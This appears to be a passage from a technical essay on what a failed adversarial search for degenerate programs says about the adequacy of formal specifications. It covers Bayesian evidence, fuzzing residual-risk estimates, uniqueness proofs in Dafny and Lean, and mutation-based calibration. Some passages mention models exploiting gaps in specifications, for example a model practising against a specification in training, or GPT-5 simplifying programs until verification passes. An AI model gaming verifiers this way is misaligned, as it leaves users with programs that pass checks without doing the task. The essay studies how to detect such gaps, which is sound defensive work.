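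Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that probabilities do not settle the matter, since geologists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. Brewer thinks these appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related assumptions. For a failed search, those assumptions would include whether the generator could have proved a degenerate program correct and whether the recogniser would have flagged it. Checking them is a good next step, but Brewer's argument does not make a search with a low detection rate any stronger as evidence.

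The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she holds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives two conditions for a hypothesis to pass severely. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must have been very likely to produce data that agreed with it less if it were false. A failed search meets the first condition for the claim that a specification is adequate, and *d* measures how well it meets the second.

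Severity is a property of the test, and Mayo and Spanos describe it as a measure of how well probed a claim is, as opposed to how probable it is. The two can differ. If a careful author writes the specification (*p* = 0.95) and a search with *d* = 0.5 fails, the specification is 97% likely to be adequate, although the search barely tested it. If the author is careless (*p* = 0.05) and a search with *d* = 0.95 fails, the specification has survived a demanding test but is still only 51% likely to be adequate. Someone deciding whether to run the program needs the probability, but readers of a report on the search mostly want to know about the test, because they can supply their own prior.

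The same test can be severe for a weak claim but not for a stronger one. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, researchers test whether an average exceeds 12, using 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 2. The sample average is 12.3, just short of the 12.4 they need to reject 12. This result is poor evidence that the true average is at most 12.1, because if it were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time. That claim therefore passes with a severity of only 0.16, while the claim that the true average is at most 13 passes with a severity of 0.9997.

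Reports of failed searches can use the same distinction. A search that tries every short constant program may severely test the claim that no such program satisfies the specification, but it may hardly test the much stronger claim that the specification is adequate.

### Many attempts without a success

An adversarial generator usually makes many attempts within one search. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 independent attempts find nothing, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below about 1%.

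A rate below 1% can still matter. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. Then a search of 300 attempts has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the fault. A model that practises against the specification during training could easily make 10,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000. The experimenters would have needed about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the fault in advance.

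The rule also bounds only this generator's success rate with this prompt. There may still be degenerate implementations that a given model writes only very rarely.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, distinguish two meanings of 95% confidence in a safety system, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant, that has passed a long series of tests without failing. An attempt that finds no degenerate implementation corresponds to a passed test. Classical 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, which is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the claim is true. In the Bayesian sense, the assessor does now believe with 95% probability that the system is within the bound, but that figure depends on what the assessor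 believed before the tests.

For a specification, the assessor needs beliefs about *q* as well as *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and 300 attempts have failed. If the assessor thinks every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely for an inadequate specification, the probability of adequacy rises to 99.9%. If the assessor thinks any fault still present would have a *q* of 0.1%, the probability rises only to 84%.

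One way to handle this is to calculate the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor state only beliefs backed by good evidence, then find the least favourable answer across all complete priors that fit those beliefs. If the assessor commits to *p* = 0.8 and says nothing about *q*, the worst-case probability of adequacy is still 0.8 after 300 failures, or any other number, because *q* might be tiny.

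The method is more useful for predicting the results of further attempts. With the same *p* and the same 300 failures, the probability that the next 300 attempts also fail is at least 94%, whatever the assessor believes about *q*. For the next 10,000 attempts, it is at least 82%. The least favourable value of *q* is about 1 in 400 for the first prediction and about 1 in 2,700 for the second. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. A failed search therefore supports a forecast about a similar amount of further searching better than one about a far larger effort.

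All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao examine what happens otherwise, using a model with a second parameter λ, the probability that one failure of the system follows directly on another. In terms of a search, λ is the probability that a successful attempt is followed by another success. When λ equals *q*, the attempts are independent. When λ is 1, the results never change from one attempt to the next, so *n* attempts provide no more information than one. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is

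(1 − *q*) (1 − (1 − λ)*q*/(1 − *q*))ⁿ⁻¹.

For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 5% if the attempts are independent, 73% if λ is 0.9 and 99% if λ is 1. The failed search would therefore be strong evidence against a success rate as high as 1% if the attempts were independent, but almost worthless if λ were 1. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

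Whether a generator's attempts count as independent depends on the claim. If a model answers the same prompt 300 times without seeing its earlier answers, the attempts are independent for a claim about that model and that prompt. But if experimenters sample 30 answers to each of ten prompts and want to make a claim about prompts in general, answers to the same prompt may tend to succeed or fail together. In that case the experimenters have closer to ten independent attempts than 300, and ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%.

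### What fuzzing research has learned from finding nothing

*Fuzzing* is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records crashes and other signs of a bug. Researchers have tried to work out what can be inferred from the many fuzzing runs that find nothing. The *residual risk* after such a run is the probability that the next input would expose a bug. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that nobody can know this probability exactly without knowing which inputs trigger the undiscovered bugs.

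*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a way around this from ecology. Ecologists surveying a forest can estimate how much they have missed from the number of species they saw exactly once. If they saw many species only once, there are probably many more they did not see. Böhme treats each path an input can take through a program as a species. The *Good–Turing estimator* divides the number of species seen once by the number of samples to estimate the probability that the next input takes a new path. An input that exposes the first bug also counts as a new species, so this probability is an upper bound on the residual risk.

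In one of his examples, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. Dividing the number of these paths by the number of inputs gives an estimated risk of 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours there were 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The rule of three would have given a much smaller upper bound after 12 hours, about 1 in 20 million, but it uses only the number of inputs, so it doesn't reflect that the fuzzer was still reaching new parts of the program.

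An adversarial generator's attempts could be counted in the same way, with strategies as the species. Suppose the generator makes 200 independent attempts against a sorting specification. It returns a constant 60 times and drops duplicates 45 times, and eight of its other strategies occur only once. The estimated probability that the next attempt uses a new strategy is 8/200, or 4%. If no strategy had occurred only once, the generator would probably have little new left to try. That would be a reason to stop this search, though another generator might start with a strategy that this one never uses.

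Böhme attaches two conditions to his estimates, and both also apply to a search for degenerate implementations. The estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. They also depend on the tool that identifies bugs, because any bug the tool does not recognise is counted as normal behaviour. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues add that there is no general way to decide which parts of a program a fuzzer can reach, since an efficient and precise method would solve software verification.

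A search can miss rare cases even within the space it covers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that it is trivial to write a small program with a branch that runs with infinitesimal probability. A specification can likewise have a gap that only one unusual program exploits.

### Searches that learn as they go

The estimates also assume that the probability of each kind of result stays constant throughout the run. This is true of a *blackbox* fuzzer, which ignores the results of earlier tests. A *greybox* fuzzer such as AFL keeps any input that reached new code and generates variations on it, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely. In Böhme's example, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 just before the six-hour mark. It then rose sharply, reaching 5,392 by the end of the week.

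Böhme found that this bias faded as the run continued and new discoveries became rare. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox runs. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls below the permitted level may need a run orders of magnitude longer.

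The rule of three fails for the same reason. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that attempt *i* succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is the product of the terms (1 − *q*ᵢ), so a failed search limits the average *q*ᵢ over those attempts to about 3/*n*, but it doesn't limit the probability that the next attempt succeeds. A language model that reads the verifier's error messages might fail 300 times because it can't prove a key fact about its degenerate program, then succeed on nearly every attempt after it finds the proof.

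Systematic searches violate the assumption in the opposite direction. Some testing tools analyse a program's code so that every new input takes a path that no earlier input took. Every path then occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate stays at 1 however long the tool runs. Böhme therefore excludes such tools from his framework. An adversarial generator instructed never to repeat a strategy would produce the same meaningless estimate.

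Even when the sampling is fixed, the standard Good–Turing estimate can be far too high, which is at least an error on the safe side. Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the three inputs that reached at least one such element, and get 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's. Their method also had smaller errors in greybox runs, but only experiments support it there, because the theory assumes a fixed distribution.

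It is therefore safer to treat the whole search as a single trial when an adversarial generator learns from its failures. The detection rate *d* in Bayes' rule is already defined for the whole search, so the formula holds however strongly one attempt influences the next. However, a search of 10,000 attempts then yields only one observation, and the experimenters cannot calculate *d* from the failed run. They have to estimate it separately by running the same search on specifications with planted faults.

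## When a proof can take the place of the search

Experimenters do not need a detection rate for a fault if they can prove that the fault is absent. One fault that a proof can rule out is a postcondition that accepts several outputs for the same input. For example, "ascending order" accepts both [ ] and [1, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3]. If a specification provably accepts only one output for each input, no adversarial generator can find another output that satisfies it.

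### The uniqueness theorem

Let *P* be the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. The specification fixes the output uniquely when the following holds for every input *x* that satisfies *P* and for all outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂:

if *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂), then *y*₁ = *y*₂.

The full specification for sorting whole numbers has this property. It requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each number as many times as the input does. Suppose two lists both satisfy it for the same input. They contain the same numbers equally often, so they have the same smallest number, and because both lists are ascending, that number comes first in each. Once that first entry is removed from each, the remaining lists are still ascending and still contain the same numbers equally often, so the argument repeats until nothing is left. The two lists are therefore identical.

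The argument fails for records sorted by key, because two different records can share the smallest remaining key and either may come next.

Besides proving uniqueness, the author needs one program *p* that meets the specification, because a contradictory postcondition accepts no output and so satisfies the uniqueness theorem trivially. Any other program *p*′ that meets the specification must then return *p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) on every valid input, so a search for different outputs cannot succeed.

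The theorem also makes ordinary tests more informative. If *p* gives the right answer on some input, the theorem implies that every other satisfying program does too, which the test alone could not show. People can therefore look for faults in the specification by running only *p*.

### Proving uniqueness with a verifier

Silva and colleagues prove the theorem in Dafny with a short piece of extra code, called a harness, that calls the method twice on equal inputs. Dafny must then prove that the results are equal. It reasons about a call using only the called method's specification, so it cannot rely on the same code having run twice. If the method changes memory, each call gets its own copy, and the harness compares the final contents too. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for C functions but compares only return values. A function that writes its answer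 into an array could therefore pass even if its specification doesn't constrain the array.

If the proof fails, the theorem may still be true. One of Silva and colleagues' examples adds neighbouring numbers, so that [1, 2, 4] becomes [3, 6]. Its postcondition fixes the length of the output and every element, but Dafny needed hints to prove that two lists satisfying it for the same input must be equal. A proof can also succeed only because a contradictory precondition admits no inputs, which makes the theorem trivially true. Silva and colleagues check for this by having Dafny try to prove a falsehood at the end of the harness. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict one another.

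Of the 3,910 Dafny methods in the dataset, 587 had a specification that allowed only one output, and the tool proved this automatically for 515 of them. Few specifications were this strict, partly because most of the methods come from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), which kept incomplete specifications for many tasks because the complete ones did not verify. The benchmark's labels were a poor substitute for proof, since 70.2% of the specifications labeled "strong" in its single-method files allowed more than one output.

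Proofs take more effort in Lean, which automates less of the work. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for a second acceptable output instead of proving that there is none. For each test input with a known answer, the tool tries random outputs and small changes to the right answer, and checks whether any of them also satisfies the postcondition. One function had to decide whether an array was a rotation of a sorted array. The draft postcondition constrained only the answer "true", so it allowed "false" for [1, 2, 3], and a program that always returned "false" would have satisfied it.

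This search is easier than the one an adversarial generator performs because it doesn't require writing a program or proving it correct. But it covers only the test inputs, about ten for each specification the system writes. Feng and colleagues also ran the search on the reference specifications of *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks, and found 13 defects in 9 minutes. Using an AI prover to compare the references with newly written specifications took about 8 hours and helped bring the total to 16.

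### Proofs that two descriptions agree

The uniqueness theorem concerns a single specification. Other methods compare the specification with a program or with another specification.

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024) built *Clover*, an early system of this kind, around GPT-4. It takes a Dafny program, its specification and a description in ordinary language, and checks each pair in both directions. Dafny proves that the program meets the specification. For each of the other five checks, GPT-4 recreates one item from another, and the system compares the result with the original. Two specifications match if Dafny proves them equivalent, two programs match if they agree on five test inputs, and GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions match. Clover requires all three items to determine a unique output for every input.

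With ten tries at each check, Clover accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook examples and none of 240 deliberately faulty variants. The individual checks varied greatly. One has GPT-4 write a new program from the specification and compares it with the original program. This check rejected just 16 of the 60 variants in which the researchers had weakened only the specification, and it also rejected 3 of the correct examples. Passing it multiplies the odds that a specification is adequate by only about 1.3. GPT-4 was not trying to exploit gaps in the specification, so it probably wrote the intended program, as a human programmer would.

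Another check has GPT-4 write a new specification from the description, then uses Dafny to try to prove it equivalent to the original. The check rejected all 60 weakened specifications, but it also rejected 7 correct examples. When the researchers weakened the description as well, it rejected only 30 of 60, because GPT-4 was now working from a description with the same gap.

Zeng and colleagues use two Dafny proofs to check a program and its specification against each other. The first must show that the program meets the specification. The second must show that any output satisfying the postcondition equals the program's output. Suppose a function should return the larger of *a* and *b*, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least *a*. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the postcondition allows 1 as well as 2, so the second proof fails. Once a program meets the specification, the second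 proof amounts to the uniqueness theorem.

The method needs no reference specification, and Dafny does both proofs automatically. Zeng and colleagues applied it to three older benchmarks, where 76%, 61% and 43% of the examples passed. They also asked three models from 2025 to write a program and a matching specification for each of a set of harder tasks, with four tries per task. The best, GPT-5, produced a passing pair for 2.65% of the tasks, often by simplifying the program until it no longer did what the task asked. Two-way proof cannot detect this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, comparing a specification with a program cannot recover an intention missing from the program.

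Comparing the specification with a trusted reference avoids that problem if the reference is right. CLEVER, by Thakur and colleagues, has two stages. The model first proves that its specification is equivalent to a hidden handwritten one, then writes a program and proves that it meets the hidden specification. For adding two numbers, the hidden specification states that the result minus *x* minus *y* is 0, so that a model cannot copy the program from it. The equivalence proofs that models found were generally longer than their correctness proofs. With ten minutes per problem, no system in the original 2025 evaluation completed more than 1 of the 161 problems. A year later, according to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, AI agents completed up to 59.

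The same audit found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Feng and colleagues' random search had flagged only 18 of the 161. At least 62 of the 143 specifications that passed the search were therefore arguably wrong, so passing it was weak evidence of adequacy.

Equivalence is too strict a test when a task has several reasonable readings. The audit classed 80 of the hidden specifications as sound. For 78 of those tasks, agents running Claude wrote a specification that they judged to be a valid reading of the description, but they could prove only 65 of these equivalent to the hidden one. The test can also be too lenient, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. Completing the second stage rules this out, because it requires a program that meets the hidden specification.

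### Specifications that should allow several outputs

A uniqueness check rejects every specification that deliberately allows more than one output for the same input. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) gives the example of a correct specification that accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4] as the elements common to two arrays.

Authors who want to pass such a check may add conditions that nobody needs. Zeng and colleagues amended the specification of a function that reports whether an array contains an odd number and, if so, the position of the first one. The original allowed any position when there was no odd number, and they made the output unique by requiring the position to equal the array's length. The new specification rejects a program that reports "not found" with position −1, although a caller who knows that there is no odd number has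 no use for a position. Feng and colleagues' system, which prefers specifications that allow only one output, made two of its 188 specifications too strong for a similar reason, for example by adding a tie-breaking rule that the task did not mention.

If a specification accepts more than one output, its author can instead prove a weaker theorem about what those outputs have in common. For record sorting, any two accepted outputs have the same keys in the same positions, because the keys form an ascending list of whole numbers with a fixed number of copies of each. That is enough for a user who wants the median key. The theorem also shows that the specification leaves open only the order of records that share a key, so a user who needs a stable sort may notice that it doesn't require one.

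### What is left for the search

A specification can allow only one output and still require the wrong one. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks was to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. A model wrote a program that returned 2ⁿ⁻¹ for *n* players, with a postcondition that required this number. Both proofs succeeded, but 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of possible results of *n* − 1 matches, not the number of arrangements of players.

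Zeng and colleagues try to catch such cases by having one model translate the specification back into ordinary language and another compare the translation with the task. The second model gave this one 5 points out of 100. However, the explanation printed with the score discusses the revenues of a ski resort, so the example is poor evidence that the model noticed the real mistake. A proof of equivalence to another specification would not reveal the mistake either if both specifications were based on the same misreading of the task.

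A uniqueness proof does not cover inputs that the precondition excludes, or qualities outside the specification, such as speed. Once the proof is done, an adversarial generator should therefore look for programs that misbehave on excluded inputs, run too slowly or leak secrets, and the recogniser has to test for these faults.

The invented figures from the previous section allow a rough comparison. The table uses the same assumed probability of allowing only one output for an adequate specification, one with an over-narrow precondition, and one that is too strong.

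| State of the specification | Before | After a failed search | After a uniqueness proof | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 80% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Weak postcondition | 10% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Precondition excludes legitimate inputs | 4% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Too strong in either part | 3% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Unwritten requirement | 3% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

The proof rules out unwritten requirements here because the earlier example counted only missing conditions on the output, such as stability. A specification that omits such a condition accepts several outputs, so the proof would fail even if nobody had thought of the condition. The search can detect the omission only if its recogniser checks for that condition. However, the search can expose a precondition that is too narrow, which the proof cannot do.

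The zeros hold for every possible program, including programs by much stronger models. The figures for the search depend on how good the generator and the recogniser are. For example, the 1.1% for weak postconditions assumes a detection rate of 0.9, and it would be 5.4% if the true rate were 0.5.

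## Measuring the search on planted faults

Experimenters still need a detection rate for the faults that no proof has ruled out, and they usually measure it by planting faults.

### Altering the program or weakening the specification

Suppose experimenters have the full sorting specification and a correct sort. They can alter the program, for example so that it drops repeated numbers, and check whether the verifier still accepts it. Or they can weaken the specification, for example by deleting the condition that each number occur as often in the output as in the input, and run the adversarial generator on the weakened specification.

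Altering the program tests the specification, which is too weak if the altered program behaves wrongly and still verifies. But the experimenters supplied the wrong program themselves, so they do not learn whether the generator would have produced it or could have proved that it met the specification. To measure the generator's detection rate, they have to weaken the specification instead and check whether the generator finds the known gap.

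The Clover check in which GPT-4 wrote new programs from weakened specifications was a test of this kind. It succeeded 16 times in 60, a detection rate of about 0.27, although GPT-4 was not searching for gaps. Bai and colleagues also delete conditions from reference specifications, but only to collect wrong outputs when their attacker has failed.

### Altered programs that still verify

Since the 1970s, software testers have altered programs to check whether their tests detect the changes. They call the method *mutation testing* and each altered program a *mutant*. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied it to specifications in *MutDafny*. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small edit to Dafny programs, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a statement. They took 30 of these from tools for other programming languages and derived 10 from 1,475 changes that Dafny programmers had made, apparently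 to fix bugs.

The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. Dafny rejected 64.6% of them and accepted 25.7%, and most of the others were not valid programs. Of the accepted mutants, 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition. That was too many to read, so the team picked 24 files at random and inspected the 284 accepted mutants in them, which took one person eight hours. They traced 77 mutants to five weak specifications, found that 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and could not tell which group the other 50 belonged to.

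One of the weak specifications was for inserting a number into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new number, so a program that returned the tree unchanged would pass. Between 2 and 27 mutants exposed each weakness. Only two exposed the weakness in the specification for a function that returns the elements common to two arrays, and a tool with slightly fewer kinds of edit could have missed it.

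The 157 harmless mutants illustrate a standard problem, which is that some mutations don't change what a program does. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 one step at a time, changing "continue while *i* < 10" to "continue while *i* ≠ 10" has no effect. An adequate specification has to accept such an *equivalent mutant*. Silva and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a mutant only if its output differs from the original's on some input they tried.

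Silva and colleagues' results also give a detection rate for faults that nobody planted. Their dataset contains 3,323 specifications that allow more than one output for some input. Their editing tool, a simple adversarial generator, automatically found a second verified program with a different output for 3,055 of them (91.9%). They obtained such programs for the other 268 by other means, which is how they know the total. The rate applies only to a generator that starts from a working program and a recogniser that flags every difference in output, including harmless ones.

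### Rejections that prove nothing

The verifier's rejection of a mutant can also be misleading. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examines a score used by FormalBench, a benchmark of specifications for Java programs. The score is the share of a program's mutants that fail verification. In one example, a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters has 33 mutants. An empty specification, which allows any output, should score 0 but scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove a range check inside some of the altered code, a failure unrelated to the postcondition. A specification that gave the exact output for every input scored 0.94 instead of 1 because two of the mutants were equivalent to the original.

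Misu and colleagues then computed the score for 55 specifications. Only 27% of the rejections happened because the postcondition ruled out what the mutant did. Another 32% were timeouts, and 40% were other verification failures in the altered code. The score still agreed well with human ratings of how much each specification covered. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.72, against 0.45 for the team's own measure on the same specifications. The score is therefore useful for ranking specifications, but a score of 0.9 does not mean the specification would exclude 90% of wrong programs.

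Their alternative uses one fixed input and one fixed output instead of a program. The verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it excludes the pair. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the pair is undecided and does not affect the score.

The same check would help when a degenerate program fails to verify and the generator may have missed the proof. The experimenters can run the program on one input and use the verifier to check whether the specification accepts the output. If the specification provably accepts a wrong output, and some correct program is known to meet it, the specification is too weak even though the generator never completed a proof.

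### Changing the specification and keeping the program

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes small edits to the specification and leaves the program unchanged. It discards any edit that makes the specification weaker, equivalent to the original, or trivially true. It then re-runs the original proof against each remaining edited specification. If the proof still passes, the program does less than the original specification allows, and a developer has to decide whether that freedom was intended.

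Goldweber and colleagues tested the tool on six specifications with planted faults, pairing each with a correct program and with an incorrect one. Eleven of the twelve runs produced a useful hint. The exception was a faulty sorting specification paired with a correct sort, for which none of the 50 edits survived. The team attributes this to extra proof hints in the sorting program, which made the proof fail. A method can therefore miss a planted fault because of the program paired with the specification.

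They also wrote 70 small proofs by hand, each testing whether a specification accepts or rejects a particular case. These exposed every planted fault, but the same team had planted the faults. A measured detection rate is more convincing when the people who design the search do not know what the faults are.

In six real verified systems, the team found ten faults, all of which the developers confirmed. The first hint of two faults came from edits to the specification. Three others came from the handwritten proofs, and five from a much simpler check for inputs or outputs that the postconditions never mention. For example, the postcondition in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services would have allowed the encryption function to return a single zero byte for any message. Of the 61 edits that survived across all the specifications tested, 13 pointed to freedom that the developers had intended.

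### Planted contradictions and the inconclusive verdict

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) planted a different kind of fault, a contradiction between a programming task's description and its tests. They altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software repositories. In one task, the description requires four-digit years, with year 1 written as "0001", but the altered test expects "001", so no program can satisfy both.

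SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before anyone attempts the task. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If the specification and the tests disagree, Lean can often produce a proof of the disagreement, which Biyani and Dvijotham call a certificate. SpecGuard can also report a conflict based on running the specification, which is weaker evidence. Its other possible results are "no conflict" and "inconclusive".

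SpecGuard had its highest detection rate, 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected contradictions in 57.0% of the altered tasks, wrongly returned "no conflict" on 8.1%, and called the remaining 34.9% inconclusive. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest share of certificates, at 51.1% of the altered tasks. When the same model acted as an LLM judge, giving a verdict by majority vote over five attempts, it detected 60.2%, slightly more than SpecGuard did with that model, but wrongly passed the remaining 39.8%.

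This distinction matters for unaltered tasks. SpecGuard raised a false alarm on 6.0% of them, but Biyani and Dvijotham report that withholding every task with a "conflict" or "inconclusive" verdict would exclude roughly 24%. The last column below applies Bayes' rule, starting from an 80% chance that the task is free of contradictions.

| Verdict (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Contradictory tasks | Unaltered tasks | Chance that the task is sound |
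|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 57.0% | 6.0% | 30% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | about 18% | 67% |
| No conflict | 8.1% | about 76% | 97% |

SpecGuard's "no conflict" multiplies the odds that a task is sound by about 9, while its "inconclusive" roughly halves them. If SpecGuard reported both as "nothing found", that result would multiply the odds by only 2.2, raising the probability that the task is sound from 80% to 90%. The judge's "no conflict" raises it to about 91%.

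An inconclusive verdict can also be correct, because in 51 of the 349 tasks the altered test checked behaviour that the description did not mention. For instance, one description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test checked a matrix product.

A report of a failed search can also distinguish "inconclusive" from "no conflict". A search is closer to inconclusive if most attempts timed out or if it ended with several suspicious programs that the generator could not prove correct. Counting such runs as ordinary failures lowers the measured detection rate and hides a warning that someone could follow up.

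A Lean certificate shows only that the two translations contradict each other. When an expert checked 60 certificates against the original tasks, 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. In one case the altered test required an error, and the certificate reported a mismatch without using that requirement. It still counted as a detection because every altered task did contain a contradiction, so a search on planted faults can easily get credit for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason.

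### A worked calibration

In this invented example, experimenters measure an adversarial generator's detection rate. They collect 60 specifications they believe are adequate, each with a correct program that verifies. They weaken each specification by deleting or loosening a condition, then run the generator on the weakened versions with the prompt, budget and recogniser they will use in real searches.

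Before the run, the experimenters have to confirm that each weakened specification accepts some wrong output, because deleting a condition does not always create a gap. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to have the same length as the input and to contain each number as often as the input does. Deleting the length condition changes nothing, because the other condition already guarantees equal length. A generator that fails to break this weakened specification has not missed a gap, because the deletion did not create one.

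Suppose the generator breaks 54 of the 60. The estimated detection rate *d* is then 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a failed search, 1/(1 − *d*), is 10, with an interval of about 5 to 21. If a new specification has an 80% prior probability of being adequate, a failed search raises that probability to 97.6%, with a range of 95% to 99% across the interval.

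A larger calibration narrows the range. If the generator broke 540 of 600, the likelihood ratio would be between about 8 and 13. The size of the calibration also limits how high a ratio it can establish. Even if the generator broke all 60, we could conclude only, by the rule of three, that *d* is at least about 0.95 and the ratio at least about 20. Demonstrating a ratio of 100 would take about 300 successes with no failures.

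The experimenters should also run the generator on the 60 original specifications to measure its false-alarm rate. If it flags three, the rate is 0.05 and the ratio falls from 10 to 9.5. They have to check whether these alarms are really false, because trusted specifications often contain faults. The VERINA team, for example, accepted 15 of the 16 defects that Feng and colleagues reported, and the last is still under review. If an original specification already has a gap, the generator may break the weakened version through that gap and be wrongly counted as having found the planted one.

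The generator must not receive information it would lack in a real search. Biyani and Dvijotham gave the agent that translates the tests both the original and the altered versions, which revealed what had changed. Detection rose from 57.0% to 73.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and by up to 25 percentage points with other models. Similarly, a generator that can see both the original specification and the weakened one only has to compare them. A generator that remembers the original from its training data has some of the same advantage.

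### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The interval from 5 to 21 accounts for chance in a sample of 60, but not for the possibility that real faults differ from planted ones.

In software testing, the case for small artificial edits rests on two hypotheses, according to *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021). The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes resemble small edits. The *coupling effect hypothesis* is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

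The evidence is mixed on whether planted faults can stand in for real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes an early comparison in which mutants and real faults caused similar errors, and later work in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. It also mentions a study of methods for deciding which tests to run first. That study concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard edits may produce too many simple mistakes in arithmetic or logic, and too few in algorithms and data structures.

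Researchers keep using mutants partly because real faults are hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce faults from curated collections of deep-learning bugs, which succeeded for only 52% of them. The paper considers a mutant useful if it is coupled to a real fault, meaning that inputs that reveal the mutant may also reveal the fault. Similarly, a planted gap in a specification is useful if a generator that can exploit it can also exploit accidental gaps.

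To make their mutants more realistic, Amaral and colleagues derived ten kinds of edit from actual bug fixes. Dafny accepted 31.5% of the resulting mutants, compared with 24.4% of those made with standard edits. Realistic mistakes may be harder for specifications to exclude, or the realistic edits may have produced more mutants that behave like the original. The acceptance rates don't distinguish between these explanations, because the team separated harmless mutants from harmful ones only in its small sample.

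Deleting a condition from a specification imitates one common natural fault. Amaral and colleagues found five weak specifications by hand, and each lacked a guarantee that one added condition could supply. Three of the five let the empty list pass, as does the GPT-4 specification that Lahiri describes.

Other natural faults look quite different. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote from a description together with faulty code. Some of the specifications accepted the faulty code. In two sets of such cases, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications in which it was misled by the code and 25 that were merely too weak. The first kind may require the wrong output, which never results from deleting a condition from a good specification. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, produced another kind of fault.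 Misu and colleagues found that the precondition excluded every valid input in 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition.

Natural faults can also hide one another. Goldweber and colleagues found three in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. The specification wrongly stopped a malicious computer from forwarding certain signed data, which made the protocol look safer than it was. Two other conditions were too weak, but the safety proof passed until the team corrected the first fault. A calibration that plants one fault at a time contains no cases where one fault hides another.

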